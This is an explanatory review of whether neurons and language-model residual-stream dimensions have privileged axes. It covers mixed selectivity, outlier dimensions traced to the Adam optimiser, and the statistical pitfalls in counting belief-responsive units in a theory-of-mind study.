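*Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* (Srivastava, Williams and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the right axes improve performance. The team trained 180 small image classifiers, rewarding some for matching the axes of a reference network and others for avoiding them. For every layer they tried, the networks that matched the reference classified images more accurately, and the gap widened in deeper layers. They suggest that biological activation functions, which resemble ReLU, could give brains preferred axes in the same way. However, they measured alignment with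 soft matching, which depends on the overall arrangement of the stimuli as well as on the axes. A network rewarded for a low score could therefore have learned a worse arrangement, which may explain some of its lower accuracy.

Artificial networks also develop class-selective units, even though faces and food don't matter to them. This counts against a simpler explanation noted by Srivastava and colleagues, that selective responses to faces or food might reflect how much these things matter to people.

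### Mixed selectivity

The case for one concept per cell is weaker in brain areas further from the senses. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal Tuning Aligns Dynamically with Object- and Texture Manifolds*, write that tuning to simple features is well established in primary visual cortex but poorly describes higher visual areas, where cells respond to varied and unpredictable things. In the frontal lobes, many cells respond to several aspects of a task at once, a property called mixed selectivity.

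*The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (Rigotti and colleagues, 2013), the standard study, analyses recordings of 237 cells from the lateral prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. The monkeys saw two different objects in sequence and had to remember both and their order. In one task they judged whether a second sequence matched the first, and in the other they picked out the objects in the right order. The objects came from a set of four, which gives 12 ordered pairs and therefore 24 conditions across the two tasks.

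Rigotti and colleagues removed every cell's average preference for one aspect of the experiment, such as which of the two tasks the monkey was doing, but could still decode that aspect from the population. Combinations of cells can still carry this information. Suppose a cell fires more for object A than for object B in one task, and more for B than for A in the other. Its average rate is the same in both tasks, so a test for cells that respond to the task would not select it. But the task can be decoded from this cell together with another that indicates which object the monkey saw.

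Mixed cells also make new computations possible. Suppose an animal must respond to picture B under rule 1 and to picture A under rule 2. One cell indicates rule 2, another indicates picture B, and a mixed cell fires only when both are present:

| Situation | Rule cell | Picture cell | Mixed cell | Rule + picture − 2 × mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1, picture A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule 1, picture B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
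| Rule 2, picture A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rule 2, picture B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last column is correct in all four situations. No weighted sum of the rule and picture cells alone could do this with a single threshold, because each cell would have to push the sum above the threshold by itself, and the two together would then wrongly do so as well.

The mixed cell in the table contains a product, which no rotation of the two pure cells can create. If cells only added the effects of rule and picture, a change of axes could separate those effects again. In the monkeys' task, cells that only added the effects of the first object, the second object and the task could generate at most eight independent activity patterns (one overall average, three for each object position and one for the task). Rigotti and colleagues estimated that the number was close to the maximum of 24 on correct trials and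 lower when the monkeys made mistakes. This drop suggests that the monkeys relied on the mixing, though the study did not manipulate the cells to confirm this.

Mixed selectivity and preferred axes can coexist, since thousands of cells could each respond to the same combination in every brain. But they have competing advantages. Concentrating a signal in a few cells uses fewer spikes and less wiring and may reduce interference, while mixing lets later cells compute more from the same population. de Varda and colleagues suggest that sensory cortex may lie at the end of a gradient where axes are strongly preferred, with language closer to the mixed end.

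### Axes that move

The rotation test assumes that a cell's direction stays fixed while the researcher averages its activity, but some cells change direction. Caltech's *Fixed or Flexible?* describes a 2026 *Nature* study in which cells in the face-selective patches of macaque inferotemporal cortex switched from a code suited to detecting faces to one suited to identifying them within about 20 milliseconds. The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate* (2026) contrasts these cells with the units of artificial networks, which keep the same tuning.

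A cell's tuning can also change with context. De Varda and colleagues cite recordings from macaque frontal cortex by Mante and colleagues (2013) in which tuning shifted with the demands of the task. A cell that separates two kinds of story in one experiment might therefore respond to something else when the same person does another task.

### Prefrontal cells and beliefs

The strongest evidence for preferred axes comes from perceptual cortex, but the belief cells were found in the frontal lobe, so the visual results may not carry over. *Distinct attentional characteristics of neurons with visual feature coding* reports axis coding of visual features in three visual areas but not in the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the prefrontal cortex. The orbitofrontal cortex could still have preferred axes for other things, such as rewards. For language, the nearest evidence is de Varda and colleagues'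 comparison of model dimensions with brain scans. It again used voxels, and they came from language regions, which differ from the regions that brain scans link to theory of mind.

The rotation test on belief cells would require recordings of many cells from each of several people who had all heard the same stories. Jamali and colleagues recorded an average of 19 cells per participant in their main experiment, which leaves few cells to match between people.

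Their results are consistent with mixed selectivity, since some of the belief cells also responded to the photograph stories. The study's controls apply to the belief cells as a group and do not show that any single cell responds only to false belief. *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices* adds that variation in other aspects of a stimulus can weaken or abolish a cell's average response to the aspect under study. Some of the 163 cells that failed the belief test may therefore have carried information about beliefs in combination with something else.

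Prefrontal cells are thus definite physical units, but probably most of them respond to more than one concept. Responding to several unrelated things as well as to false beliefs does not by itself make a language model's dimension unlike a prefrontal cell.

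## Does training give the residual stream preferred axes?

The rotation argument shows that a transformer's architecture treats all axes of the residual stream alike, but training may not. In most trained language models, a few native dimensions have unusually large values, and researchers have traced much of this to Adam, long the standard algorithm for adjusting weights. There is newer evidence on the separate question of whether native dimensions also carry more meaning than random ones.

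### Outlier dimensions

Tim Dettmers, who works on running large models with low-precision numbers, found that some dimensions of the residual stream reach values up to 20 times larger than those in the other dimensions. These outlier dimensions, also called outlier channels, make it harder to represent the stream accurately in low precision. A 4-bit number has only 16 levels. If they must cover the range from −20 to 20, they are about 2.7 apart, and most ordinary values between −1 and 1 round to the same number.

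In 2023, Elhage and colleagues pointed out a second puzzle, which is why the large values lie along the axes, whatever they do for the model. A feature in a random direction is spread over so many dimensions that even a very strong one should not produce a very large value in any of them. In their 200-million-parameter model, they counted a dimension as an outlier if its value ever went above 6 or below −6 in a batch of 128 texts of 1,024 tokens each. A typical layer had 20 to 60 outliers among its 1,280 dimensions, and the number grew from layer to layer.

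*Mitigating the Impact of Outlier Channels for Language Model Quantization* (2024) tracks outlier dimensions through training. They appear early and quickly become numerous, then their share declines and levels off. They are most common where a layer takes its input from the residual stream. The largest ones differ from ordinary dimensions mainly in having an average value far from zero, rather than in how widely they vary.

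A dimension with a large but steady value need not carry information about the text. In the belief study, for example, adding 20 to a dimension on all 76 trials would not change the order of the trials, so the rank test would give the same result. Outliers are therefore evidence that some axes are special, but not that those axes respond to anything in particular.

### Why a random basis has a kurtosis of 3

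The cut-off of 6 is arbitrary, so Elhage and colleagues looked for a more general measure. They took all the coordinates of the stream at one token as a sample of numbers and computed its kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are:

kurtosis = average of (x − x̄)⁴ / (average of (x − x̄)²)²

where x̄ is the average coordinate. They then averaged the result over many tokens. A normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, has a kurtosis of 3, and a few extreme values push the figure up because of the fourth power.

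If no axis is special, each feature points in a random direction, and the kurtosis should be 3. Drawing every coordinate independently from a normal distribution and rescaling the vector gives a random direction, so the coordinates of one feature look like a normal sample. The activation vector is a weighted sum of such features. A sum of independent normal variables is also normal, and a normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3.

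To see how sensitive the measure is, suppose that 1,279 dimensions follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and the last one is 20. The average fourth power is about 128 and the average square about 1.31, so the kurtosis is 128 / 1.31², or roughly 74. A random rotation spreads the 20 over all 1,280 dimensions, and the kurtosis falls to about 3.

Elhage and colleagues found kurtosis far above 3 in their model's activations. After they randomly rotated the same activations, it was almost exactly 3. They point out that a high value shows that the basis is privileged, but a value of 3 does not prove that it isn't. A dimension that followed Tom's beliefs perfectly but had values of ordinary size would not raise the kurtosis.

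### Ruling out normalisation and rounding

LayerNorm was one possible cause, since it is the only step in running a standard transformer that depends on the stream's axes. Elhage and colleagues trained a model with the single-scale normalisation described earlier, which works the same way in every rotated basis. Its activations were about as heavy-tailed as before, and if anything more so.

Rounding was another possible cause. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a small number can vanish when added to a large one. In one common 16-bit format, 256 + 0.5 gives 256. Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had suggested that a model might therefore do better if it kept large and small features on separate axes. Rotating a finished model had barely changed its loss, which counts against this idea. But rounding might still matter during training, when the gradients (the numbers used to adjust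 each weight) also vary enormously in size.

Elhage and colleagues therefore trained two more models with fixed random rotations built in. In the "shared rotation" model, every block applied the same rotation when it read from the stream and undid it when it wrote back, so the blocks' weights all used one set of axes and the stream used another. In the "independent rotations" model, every read and every write had its own rotation, so no two blocks used the same axes. Both models reached essentially the same loss as the ordinary one.

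| Model | Kurtosis in the stream's own axes | Kurtosis in the axes that the blocks' weights use |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Far above 3 | (the same axes) |
| Shared rotation | About 3 | Far above 3, much like the ordinary model |
| Independent rotations | About 3 | Slightly raised, mostly in early layers |

The outliers followed the weights' axes rather than the stream's. They also depended on many layers sharing the same axes, since a single layer in its own basis produced only a slight effect. Neither model predicted text any worse, so the alignment with the axes looks like an unnecessary side effect of training. Elhage and colleagues concluded by elimination that Adam was the most likely cause, though they allowed that another mechanism might be responsible.

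### How Adam singles out axes

The simplest training algorithm, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), changes a weight w in proportion to its gradient g:

w ← w − ηg

where η is the learning rate. Adam instead keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square, and divides the first by the root of the second. Leaving out a correction for the early steps, this is

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

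v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η × m / (√v + ε)

where β₁ and β₂ set how slowly the averages change and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A weight whose gradients are always small thus moves about as far as one whose gradients are always large.

Adam depends on the choice of axes because it squares each gradient component separately. Suppose two weights have the gradient (3, 4). SGD moves them by −η(3, 4). In the rotated axes used earlier, the gradient is (5, 0), and SGD's step of −η(5, 0) is the same movement. Adam's first step, with bias correction, depends only on the sign of each component. In the native axes it is −η(1, 1). In the rotated axes it is −η(1, 0), which becomes −η(0.6, 0.8) when rotated back, so the two runs differ from the first step.

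*Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) proves that SGD is always rotation-equivariant in this sense. *An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer* (2023) applies the point to the residual stream. If two transformers start as rotated copies of each other and train on the same data in the same order, they give the same outputs at every step with SGD, but not with Adam.

SGD should give the residual stream no preferred axes. Researchers usually draw the starting weights from a normal distribution, under which any set of weights is as likely as its rotated copy. If SGD turns the rotated copy into a rotated version of the same final model, then a trained model is also as likely as any of its rotations, and an axis could stand out only by chance.

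In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) tested the mechanism inside attention heads, where rotating two of the matrices together doesn't change what the head computes. He trained pairs of small transformers to add numbers modulo 47. Each pair started out computing the same function, but with differently rotated heads. Control pairs had no rotation, and their weights differed by a perturbation of 10⁻⁷. After one step of Adam, the difference in outputs was already four orders of magnitude larger for the rotated pairs than for the controls, and by the end of training the matrix products that determine attention differed by 56%. The rotated pairs stayed as close as the controls when trained with SGD, or with a version of Adam that replaces the separate v for each weight with one shared value. Adam therefore breaks the symmetry by giving each weight its own step size,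 not by adapting step sizes in general.

This experiment concerned the axes within a head, not the residual stream, and Singh did not look at outliers. It is still unclear how unequal step sizes build up into a dimension 20 times larger than the rest.

### Training with other algorithms

Elhage and colleagues had not run the direct test, which was to train a language model without Adam. Diego Caples and Rob Neuhaus did so in 2024, in an experiment that de Varda and colleagues cite. They trained the same 12-million-parameter transformer on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with SGD plus momentum, a running average of the gradient that, like SGD itself, does not depend on the choice of axes. They reported that excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 throughout training with SGD. They ran SGD for about 16 times as many steps, until it matched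 the Adam model's loss, so poorer training does not explain the difference.

SGD is too slow for large models, so the later evidence comes from algorithms such as Muon. Muon treats the update to a weight matrix as a whole and makes it equally strong in all the directions in which it acts. This rule does not depend on the choice of axes. *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization* (2025) combines Muon with single-scale normalisation and an extra learned matrix after the token lookup. A 1.4-billion-parameter model trained this way on a trillion tokens had an excess kurtosis of 0.04, compared with about 1,819 for a comparison model trained with Adam.

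Muon alone did not eliminate the excess kurtosis. *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training* (2025) lists a released model that differs from the Adam model only in using Muon for training. Its excess kurtosis was about 80% lower than the Adam model's, but still 361. That model kept ordinary normalisation, which gives each dimension its own learned gain, so its axes were not fully interchangeable even with Muon.

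Other results point to more than one cause. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) reports that large step sizes set separately for each weight are crucial for producing outliers, and that the optimisers Shampoo and SOAP, which scale updates along combinations of weights, reduce them. Removing the standard normalisation layers also reduced them. *μnit Scaling* (2025) changes how a model scales its weights and activations. Its models, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, had no outliers in the inputs to their blocks, but the paper does not identify the mechanism.

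Some findings conflict with the Adam explanation. *S2D* (2026) shows large outliers with both Muon and AdamW, a common variant of Adam. It also finds worse outliers in models that link images to text when those models have been trained more extensively. In *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026), Muon gave lower kurtosis than Adam on four of eight tasks, slightly higher on two and about the same on two. This second comparison is weak evidence about where outliers come from, because it involved fine-tuning, which starts from an already trained model.

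Part of the disagreement may come from mixing up the two puzzles that Elhage and colleagues separated. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) proposes that outliers help a model rescale its activations. Normalisation divides the stream by its overall size, so one huge value shrinks everything else. In a stream of 1,280 dimensions of size 1, raising one of them to 100 makes the rest about three times smaller after normalisation. When the researchers gave a model a separate learned way to rescale its activations, its outliers stayed low throughout training. But the overall size is the same in any basis, so a huge value along any direction would have the same effect. The need for rescaling can therefore explain why models develop large values under several training algorithms, but not why those values sit on axes, which Adam's treatment of single weights explains.

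### Do native dimensions match anything?

This evidence doesn't show that beliefs, or anything else, are easier to find in a native dimension than in a random direction. In November 2026, De Varda and colleagues used the rotation test described earlier to check this, matching each target, such as a voxel, to the single dimension that correlated with it best.

They tested 12 language models from six families, with between 124 million and 3 billion parameters. Nine were transformers and three were Mamba models, which have a residual stream but no attention. They recorded the residual stream after every block and averaged it over the words of each sentence. They left out the first token, final punctuation and special tokens because the activations there were often orders of magnitude larger and had inflated the results.

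A small example shows how large values could do that. Suppose one dimension carries a feature with a standard deviation of 1 and another carries an unrelated signal with a standard deviation of 20. In the native axes, the first dimension correlates perfectly with the feature. After a 45-degree rotation, both axes contain equal parts of the two signals, and each correlates with the feature at only 0.05. The best native axis would match the feature far better than either rotated axis, just because the large signal had an axis to itself.

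The targets were of three kinds. The first was the dimensions of another language model, compared over 627 sentences, with Pythia-160M in every pair. The second was brain scans, from two experiments, of people reading those sentences. The third was a set of linguistic properties: whether an invented word had a proper ending, whether a sentence was grammatical, whether a statement put a thing in the right category ("caterpillars, and other insects" versus "gems"), and how people rated 13,372 words for sensory and emotional qualities.

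| Target | Average correlation lost after a random rotation | Where native axes did better |
|---|---|---|
| Another language model | 0.021 | 12 of 12 pairs |
| Brain scans, first experiment | 0.011 | 12 of 12 models |
| Brain scans, second experiment | 0.019 | 12 of 12 models |
| Endings of invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 models |
| Grammar | 0.018 | 12 of 12 models |
| Category membership | 0.046 | 10 of 12 models |
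| Sensory ratings | 0.054 | 11 of 12 models |
| Emotional ratings | 0.032 | 9 of 12 models |

The preference for native axes is consistent but small. A random rotation reduces the average correlation between models from 0.27 to 0.25, or by about 8%. Two copies of Pythia-160M trained from different random initializations match somewhat better in native axes, at 0.30, but rotation reduces their correlation by about as much.

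The losses for brain scans were larger in relative terms, at 17% and 27%, but the starting values were only 0.065 and 0.071. These values were low largely because the scans are noisy. Even the most reliable fifth of the voxels correlated with themselves across sessions at only 0.09 in one experiment and 0.13 in the other. The team counted strong negative correlations as matches. When they counted only positive ones, the preference in the second brain experiment became marginal, which they attribute to the late layers of the largest GPT-2 model, where all dimensions rise and fall together.

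Among the grammatical tests, the advantage seemed larger for irregular forms and agreement than for purely structural properties such as quantifiers. Kryvosheieva and colleagues also found shared units for agreement but hardly any for quantifiers, so testing native dimensions one by one, as they did, may work better for some properties than for others.

### How far the native axes fall short

De Varda and colleagues also searched for the rotation that gives the best possible match, and it matched better than the native axes for every model and every target. For the linguistic properties, the best rotations reached average correlations from about 0.59 for category membership to 0.78 for grammar, far above those of the native axes. A single rotation fitted to all 16 tasks together came within 0.015 of these results, so the improvement did not require a separate rotation for each property.

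For one yes-or-no property, finding the best rotation means training a linear classifier and making its direction an axis. The high scores therefore show that these properties can be read easily from the stream, but along directions that combine many native dimensions. If individual dimensions already detected these properties, the best rotation would barely have raised the scores.

The gap was narrower on the brain scans. With all voxels of the language network included, the average correlations in the first experiment were 0.037 for random axes, 0.044 for native axes and 0.057 for the best rotation. In the second experiment they were 0.036, 0.047 and 0.067. In both, the correlation for native axes was about a third of the way from the random value to the best one. De Varda and colleagues call such axes "partially canonical".

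They looked for a benefit of the native axes and found that linear readouts are sparser in them. For each property, they fitted a regression to predict it from all of a layer's dimensions, then measured the kurtosis of the weights. In every model, the weight was more concentrated in a few dimensions than it was after rotation. Sparse readouts may keep different kinds of information from interfering, but the team did not test this. The regression is also not part of the model, so the result does not show that the model's later layers rely on the same few dimensions.

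The preference develops during training. De Varda and colleagues followed pairs of Pythia models of five sizes, each pair differing only in its random seed, through 29 stages of training. Before training, the native axes matched better than rotated ones by 0.003 on average, which could be chance. By the end, the difference was 0.014. Most of the increase came after about 60 billion tokens, and the difference was still growing at the last stage. Outlier dimensions, however, are already numerous early in training, so the two effects may have partly different causes.

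The dimensions of a trained model are therefore not entirely arbitrary. Testing them one at a time will reveal slightly more than testing random mixtures of them. But given the same results, a dimension that responds to a property is unlikely to be the model's detector for it.

### What task and architecture predict

The main theory of why networks agree on axes does not predict a preference in the residual stream, so even a small one needs an explanation. Yamins and Nayebi argue that hard tasks have few good solutions, so networks that solve them end up alike. They also use the proof described earlier to derive a minimum for how many units match between two networks. If the task needs at least m working nonlinear units in a layer of d units, at least a fraction m/d of the first network's units must have a counterpart in the second. For example, if the task needs at least 600 such units in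 a layer of 1,000, at least 60% must match.

In a transformer, this reasoning applies to MLP neurons and to attention heads. Heads should match only as wholes, because the coordinates inside a head can be rotated without changing its output. The residual streams of two models should agree only up to a linear map, so their individual dimensions need not match. Yamins and Nayebi use this to explain why an earlier study of vision transformers, which compared residual streams, found little agreement between single coordinates.

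Experiments on image networks also give reason for caution about the theory. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, compared networks trained from different random initializations. The networks' units did not converge on the same axes, even in very wide networks where each unit had its own nonlinear function. The tasks may have been too easy to force convergence. They also found that when a new network with a residual stream started from the first two blocks of an old one, kept frozen, its units matched the old network's much better throughout. Two models can therefore have similar axes because they share some training history, regardless of what the axes represent. De Varda and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by comparing models from separate families.

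The theory is compatible with the measured preference because it covers only what a task forces on any good solution, not what a particular training algorithm adds. De Varda and colleagues suggest that the stream's dimensions inherit their preferences from MLP neurons. Adam separately adjusts each weight that links a neuron to a dimension. If some dimensions end up getting most of their input from a few neurons as a result, they will respond much as those neurons do. A neuron that supplies a quarter of a dimension's variance, independently of the rest, correlates with it at 0.5. If 4,096 independent neurons contributed equally, each would correlate with it at only 0.016. If the suggestion is right, models trained with SGD should lack both the preference and the outliers, but de Varda and colleagues did not run that comparison.

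### The direction of the next word

*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* proposes a different candidate for a special direction in the stream. A model chooses the next token by taking the dot product of the final stream vector with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary and picking the token with the highest result. The paper calls the winning token's stored vector the prediction direction, and studies how the rest of the stream is arranged around it in 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters.

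On prompts with one-word answers, the part of the stream close to the prediction direction had fewer than 20 effective dimensions in every model, however wide the stream was. Disturbing the directions nearest to the prediction direction changed the output immediately, while disturbing the next group changed it several tokens later. The large remainder of the stream had little direct effect on the next token, but the models still needed it. Some of this ordering comes from the method, which sorts the stream's directions by closeness to the prediction before measuring their effects.

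A privileged direction in this sense changes with every token and usually combines many dimensions, so it is not a privileged axis. Rotating the model rotates the stored vectors along with the stream, so the dot products and everything the paper measures from them stay the same. The result is therefore consistent with the rotation argument, under which some directions can still matter more than others.

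Oskin provides the clearest evidence that the remaining directions are interchangeable. In his 12-layer models, attention wrote its results roughly perpendicular to the final prediction at every layer, at angles of 75 to 96 degrees. Small rotations that turned those results towards the prediction did 64 to 84 times as much damage as random rotations of the same size. As long as the results pointed away from the prediction, the choice of axes hardly mattered. Oskin built 13 different rotations into the stream across 25 training runs, and all the runs reached the same quality. He also picked a random basis in advance and trained a model to organise its middle layers around it, without reducing performance.

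In belief experiments, a dimension might also respond because of the prediction direction. By the last word of the question about Charles's wallet, a model may already lean towards "counter" in one version of the story and "floor" in the other. Its activations would then tend to differ in every dimension where the stored vectors for those two words differ, even if those dimensions don't represent what Charles thinks. None of the 16 linguistic tasks that de Varda and colleagues used involves beliefs, so we don't know whether native dimensions have even a small advantage in belief tasks.

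## What a count of responsive units can show

Native dimensions carry slightly more meaning than random mixtures of them, so counting how many respond to false beliefs is reasonable. Interpreting that count requires knowing how many dimensions would pass the same test by chance. In layer 25 of Falcon-40B, where Jamali and colleagues found the largest share of responsive dimensions, about 516 of 8,192 passed.

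### Half a million tests

At a significance threshold of 0.05, a unit with no real response passes 5% of the time. With 14 independent tests of such units, the chance of at least one false positive is about 50%. A layer of 8,192 dimensions should produce about 410 false positives. The study ran 499,712 tests on Falcon-40B, counting every layer and the input, which should produce about 25,000 false positives.

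One standard correction for multiple tests is the Bonferroni correction, which limits the family-wise error rate, the chance of even one false positive across all tests. It divides the threshold by the number of tests, so the threshold for one layer is 0.05 / 8,192, or about 0.000006. For the whole model it is about 0.0000001.

In the belief study, a dimension passes the uncorrected Mann-Whitney test if one type of trial has the higher value in about 63% of the 1,444 pairs compared. It would need about 80% with a Bonferroni correction for the dimensions in one layer, and about 86% with a correction for those in the whole model.

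The other correction limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the units that pass. In the version by Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg, one sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with 0.05 × k/m. Every test up to the last one below its cut-off passes. With ten tests, the five smallest p-values might be these, with the other five all above 0.2:

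| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni cut-off | Benjamini-Hochberg cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.005 | 0.025 |

Without correction five tests pass, with Bonferroni two, and with Benjamini-Hochberg four.

In *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues showed what can happen without a correction for multiple comparisons. They scanned a dead salmon while showing it 48 photographs of people in social situations and asking it what the people were feeling. A full scan of this kind has about 130,000 voxels. Using an uncorrected threshold of 0.001 and counting only clusters of at least three voxels, they found one cluster of activity in the salmon's brain cavity and another in its spinal column. They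 then repeated the analysis twice, limiting first the false discovery rate and then the family-wise error rate, the second time with a method that, unlike Bonferroni, allows for the similarity of neighbouring voxels. They found no active voxels either time, even when they raised the permitted error rate from 5% to 25%.

Jamali and colleagues (2023) report a significance threshold of 0.05 and describe no correction for the number of tests. A critic could argue that if 410 dimensions should pass by chance and 516 did, about four in five of the responsive dimensions could be false positives.

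### Why 5% is the wrong baseline

The study's results count against this criticism. In the smaller models' best layers, an average of 0.6% of dimensions responded, far below 5%. In Falcon-40B, no dimension responded from the input through layer 8, although about 74,000 tests at the nominal 5% rate should have produced some 3,700 false positives.

The likely reason is that the 76 trials were 38 pairs of nearly identical stories, while the Mann-Whitney test assumes that all the trials are unrelated. A dimension might have a high value for both stories about Charles's wallet and a low value for both stories about Ned's apple. The test counts this variation between topics as noise. But every topic appears once in each group, so most of the variation cancels in the comparison, and the groups differ by less than they would if the trials were unrelated.

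The input is the extreme case because the question has the same words in both versions. Its initial token vectors are therefore identical, so U is exactly 722 for every dimension and a false positive is impossible.

Further up, the rate depends on the correlation ρ between the two members of a pair. If n is the number of pairs and σ the standard deviation across trials, the test assumes that the difference between the group averages has a variance of 2σ²/n. The real variance is

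(2σ²/n) × (1 − ρ)

so a unit with no response passes with probability

P(|Z| > 1.96 / √(1 − ρ))

where Z follows a standard normal distribution. The same holds approximately for ranks. Jamali and colleagues do not report ρ, so the figures below are an illustrative calculation and not a result of their study.

| Correlation within pairs | Chance rate | Expected false positives in 8,192 dimensions |
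|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 410 |
| 0.25 | 2.4% | 194 |
| 0.5 | 0.56% | 46 |
| 0.75 | 0.009% | Fewer than 1 |

If the correlation were 0.5, the chance rate would be close to the small models' 0.6%, but this match does not show that the correlation is 0.5. Falcon-40B's 6.3% would then be about 11 times the chance rate. The study may also have missed some responsive dimensions, because at the same correlation a paired test such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test could detect differences about 30% smaller than the study's test could.

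The right baseline may also change from layer to layer. The correlation is 1 at the input and falls as attention brings in details that differ between the two stories. Even if these details vary from pair to pair and have no consistent link to belief, they would raise the chance rate towards 5%. Larger models may pick up more such details. Some of the increase in responsive dimensions with depth and model size could therefore be false positives.

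### What shuffling the words does

Shuffling can change the correlation within pairs, so the results from the shuffled stories are inconclusive. The study's examples show that the words of each story were shuffled separately, so two stories that had shared whole sentences now shared only most of their words. If this lowered the correlation, it raised the chance rate, and the drop in responsive dimensions is stronger evidence than it appears.

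The opposite is also possible. A model that cannot make sense of a shuffled story might process the question much as it would without a story. The activations within each pair would then be more alike, which would lower the chance rate and, with it, the number of responsive dimensions. Distinguishing these possibilities would require measuring the correlation between paired activations for both intact and shuffled stories.

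### When units respond together

If the 8,192 tests in a layer were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false positive, the number of false positives would usually be within 40 of 410, and a count of 516 would be clear evidence of a real effect. But each attention head and MLP neuron writes to many dimensions at once, so dimensions tend to vary together.

Suppose that half the variance in each unit's test score comes from a factor F that all units share, and the other half is independent:

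score = √½ × F + √½ × (the unit's own noise)

Both F and the noise follow a standard normal distribution, and a unit passes if its score is above 1.96 or below −1.96. F could be something irrelevant to belief that happens to differ between the two groups, such as the emotional tone of the stories.

| Value of F | Units that pass | Number out of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 46 |
| 1 | 3.8% | 310 |
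| 2 | 22% | 1,800 |
| 3 | 59% | 4,800 |

Averaged over many experiments, 5% of units still pass. In any single experiment the share could be almost anything, and all the passing units together count as one coincidence. If there is no real effect, about 21% of experiments would still have a share of 6.3% or more. If the correlation within pairs is also 0.5, the 21% falls to about 1.7%.

Finding responsive dimensions in several models does not rule out such a coincidence, because every model was given the same 76 stories. If the false-belief stories happened to be gloomier than the others, dimensions in all the models might respond to that difference in tone.

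Treating related measurements as independent is called pseudoreplication. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, examined one issue of *Nature Neuroscience*, found it in 12% of the papers and suspected it in another 36%. In the belief study, Jamali and colleagues compared how strongly the responsive dimensions of Falcon-40B differed between trial types on correctly and incorrectly sorted trials, and reported a p-value of 1.6 × 10⁻⁶². That value fits a t-test with roughly 1,030 degrees of freedom, which would come from treating 516 dimensions as independent in each condition. There were only 76 trials, so the evidence is much weaker than the p-value suggests.

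The comparison between large and small models has a milder version of the problem. Four of the six large models are fine-tuned or merged versions of LLaMA, so the six are not independent tests of whether size matters.

### The best of 61 layers

For each model, the study reports the layer with the highest share of responsive dimensions. The highest of many noisy values is usually above their average, even if all the layers are equally unresponsive.

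Neighbouring layers share most of their residual stream, so 61 layers do not give 61 independent chances of an extreme result. If they gave five independent chances, the 21% chance of seeing at least 6.3% would rise to about 70%, and the 1.7% chance would rise to about 8%. Larger models usually have more layers, and therefore more chances of an extreme result.

The decoding results are safer in this respect, because Jamali and colleagues averaged each model's decoding accuracy over all its layers. The researchers could also average the share of responsive dimensions over all layers, or use some of the stories to choose the best layer and the rest to count its responsive dimensions.

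### Baselines that keep the structure

A permutation test can deal with the pairs, the shared factors and the choice of layer all at once:

1. For each of the 38 pairs, toss a coin and swap the labels "true belief" and "false belief" if it lands heads.
2. Repeat the whole analysis with the new labels, including the test on every dimension and the choice of the best layer.
3. Record the share of responsive dimensions in that layer.
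4. Do this many times, and see how often the share is at least as high as with the real labels.

The activations stay the same throughout, so the correlations between stories and between units do too. The test is also cheap, since the model doesn't have to run again. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the p-value for this kind of test as

p = (1 + number of shuffled results at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

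where B is the number of repetitions. With 20 repetitions the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, and with 100 it is 0.0099. Here the single p-value covers the whole count, so it needs no correction for 499,712 tests. It would not identify which dimensions are responsive, or show that they respond to Charles's belief and not to the falling wallet.

Researchers can also compare the real result with rotated activations or with a model whose weights are random. These comparisons answer different questions.

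| What changes | What stays the same | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Labels, swapped within pairs | The activations | Whether the trial types differ consistently |
| Axes, by a random rotation | All distances between activations | Whether native axes respond more than others |
| The model's weights, reset at random | The architecture and the stories | Whether the response comes from training |

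Rotating the axes can raise or lower the count of responsive units. In the Hadamard example, rotation turned one responsive unit into four, but a signal already weakly aligned with many axes could produce fewer responsive units after rotation. If Falcon-40B also had around 516 responsive dimensions in most rotations, the signal might be real but would not be specially aligned with the native axes. Outlier dimensions complicate this test because a rotation spreads their large values over every axis. de Varda and colleagues measured correlations on held-out items instead of counting units, and they kept both members of each minimal pair on the same side of the split.

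*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes an experiment with BERT, an older language model, in which all the weights were random. Some directions in which its activations varied still correlated "significantly" with whether a film review was positive or negative. Correcting for multiple tests should remove these weak correlations.

The same paper shows a harder problem that correction does not solve. Simple classifiers predicted the sentiment of reviews from every layer of the trained BERT far more accurately than guessing, but at no layer were they significantly more accurate than classifiers using the same layer of 100 randomly reset copies. The words themselves carry much of the sentiment, and some of that information remains after passing through random layers. For parts of speech, only the middle layers of the trained model gave better results than the random copies.

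Another experiment, using place names, had a different result. In Pythia-160M, the initial token vectors already explained about 45% of the variation in the places' latitude and longitude. This fell to about 38% after the vectors passed through random layers, while the trained model's final layers explained clearly more than the random ones.

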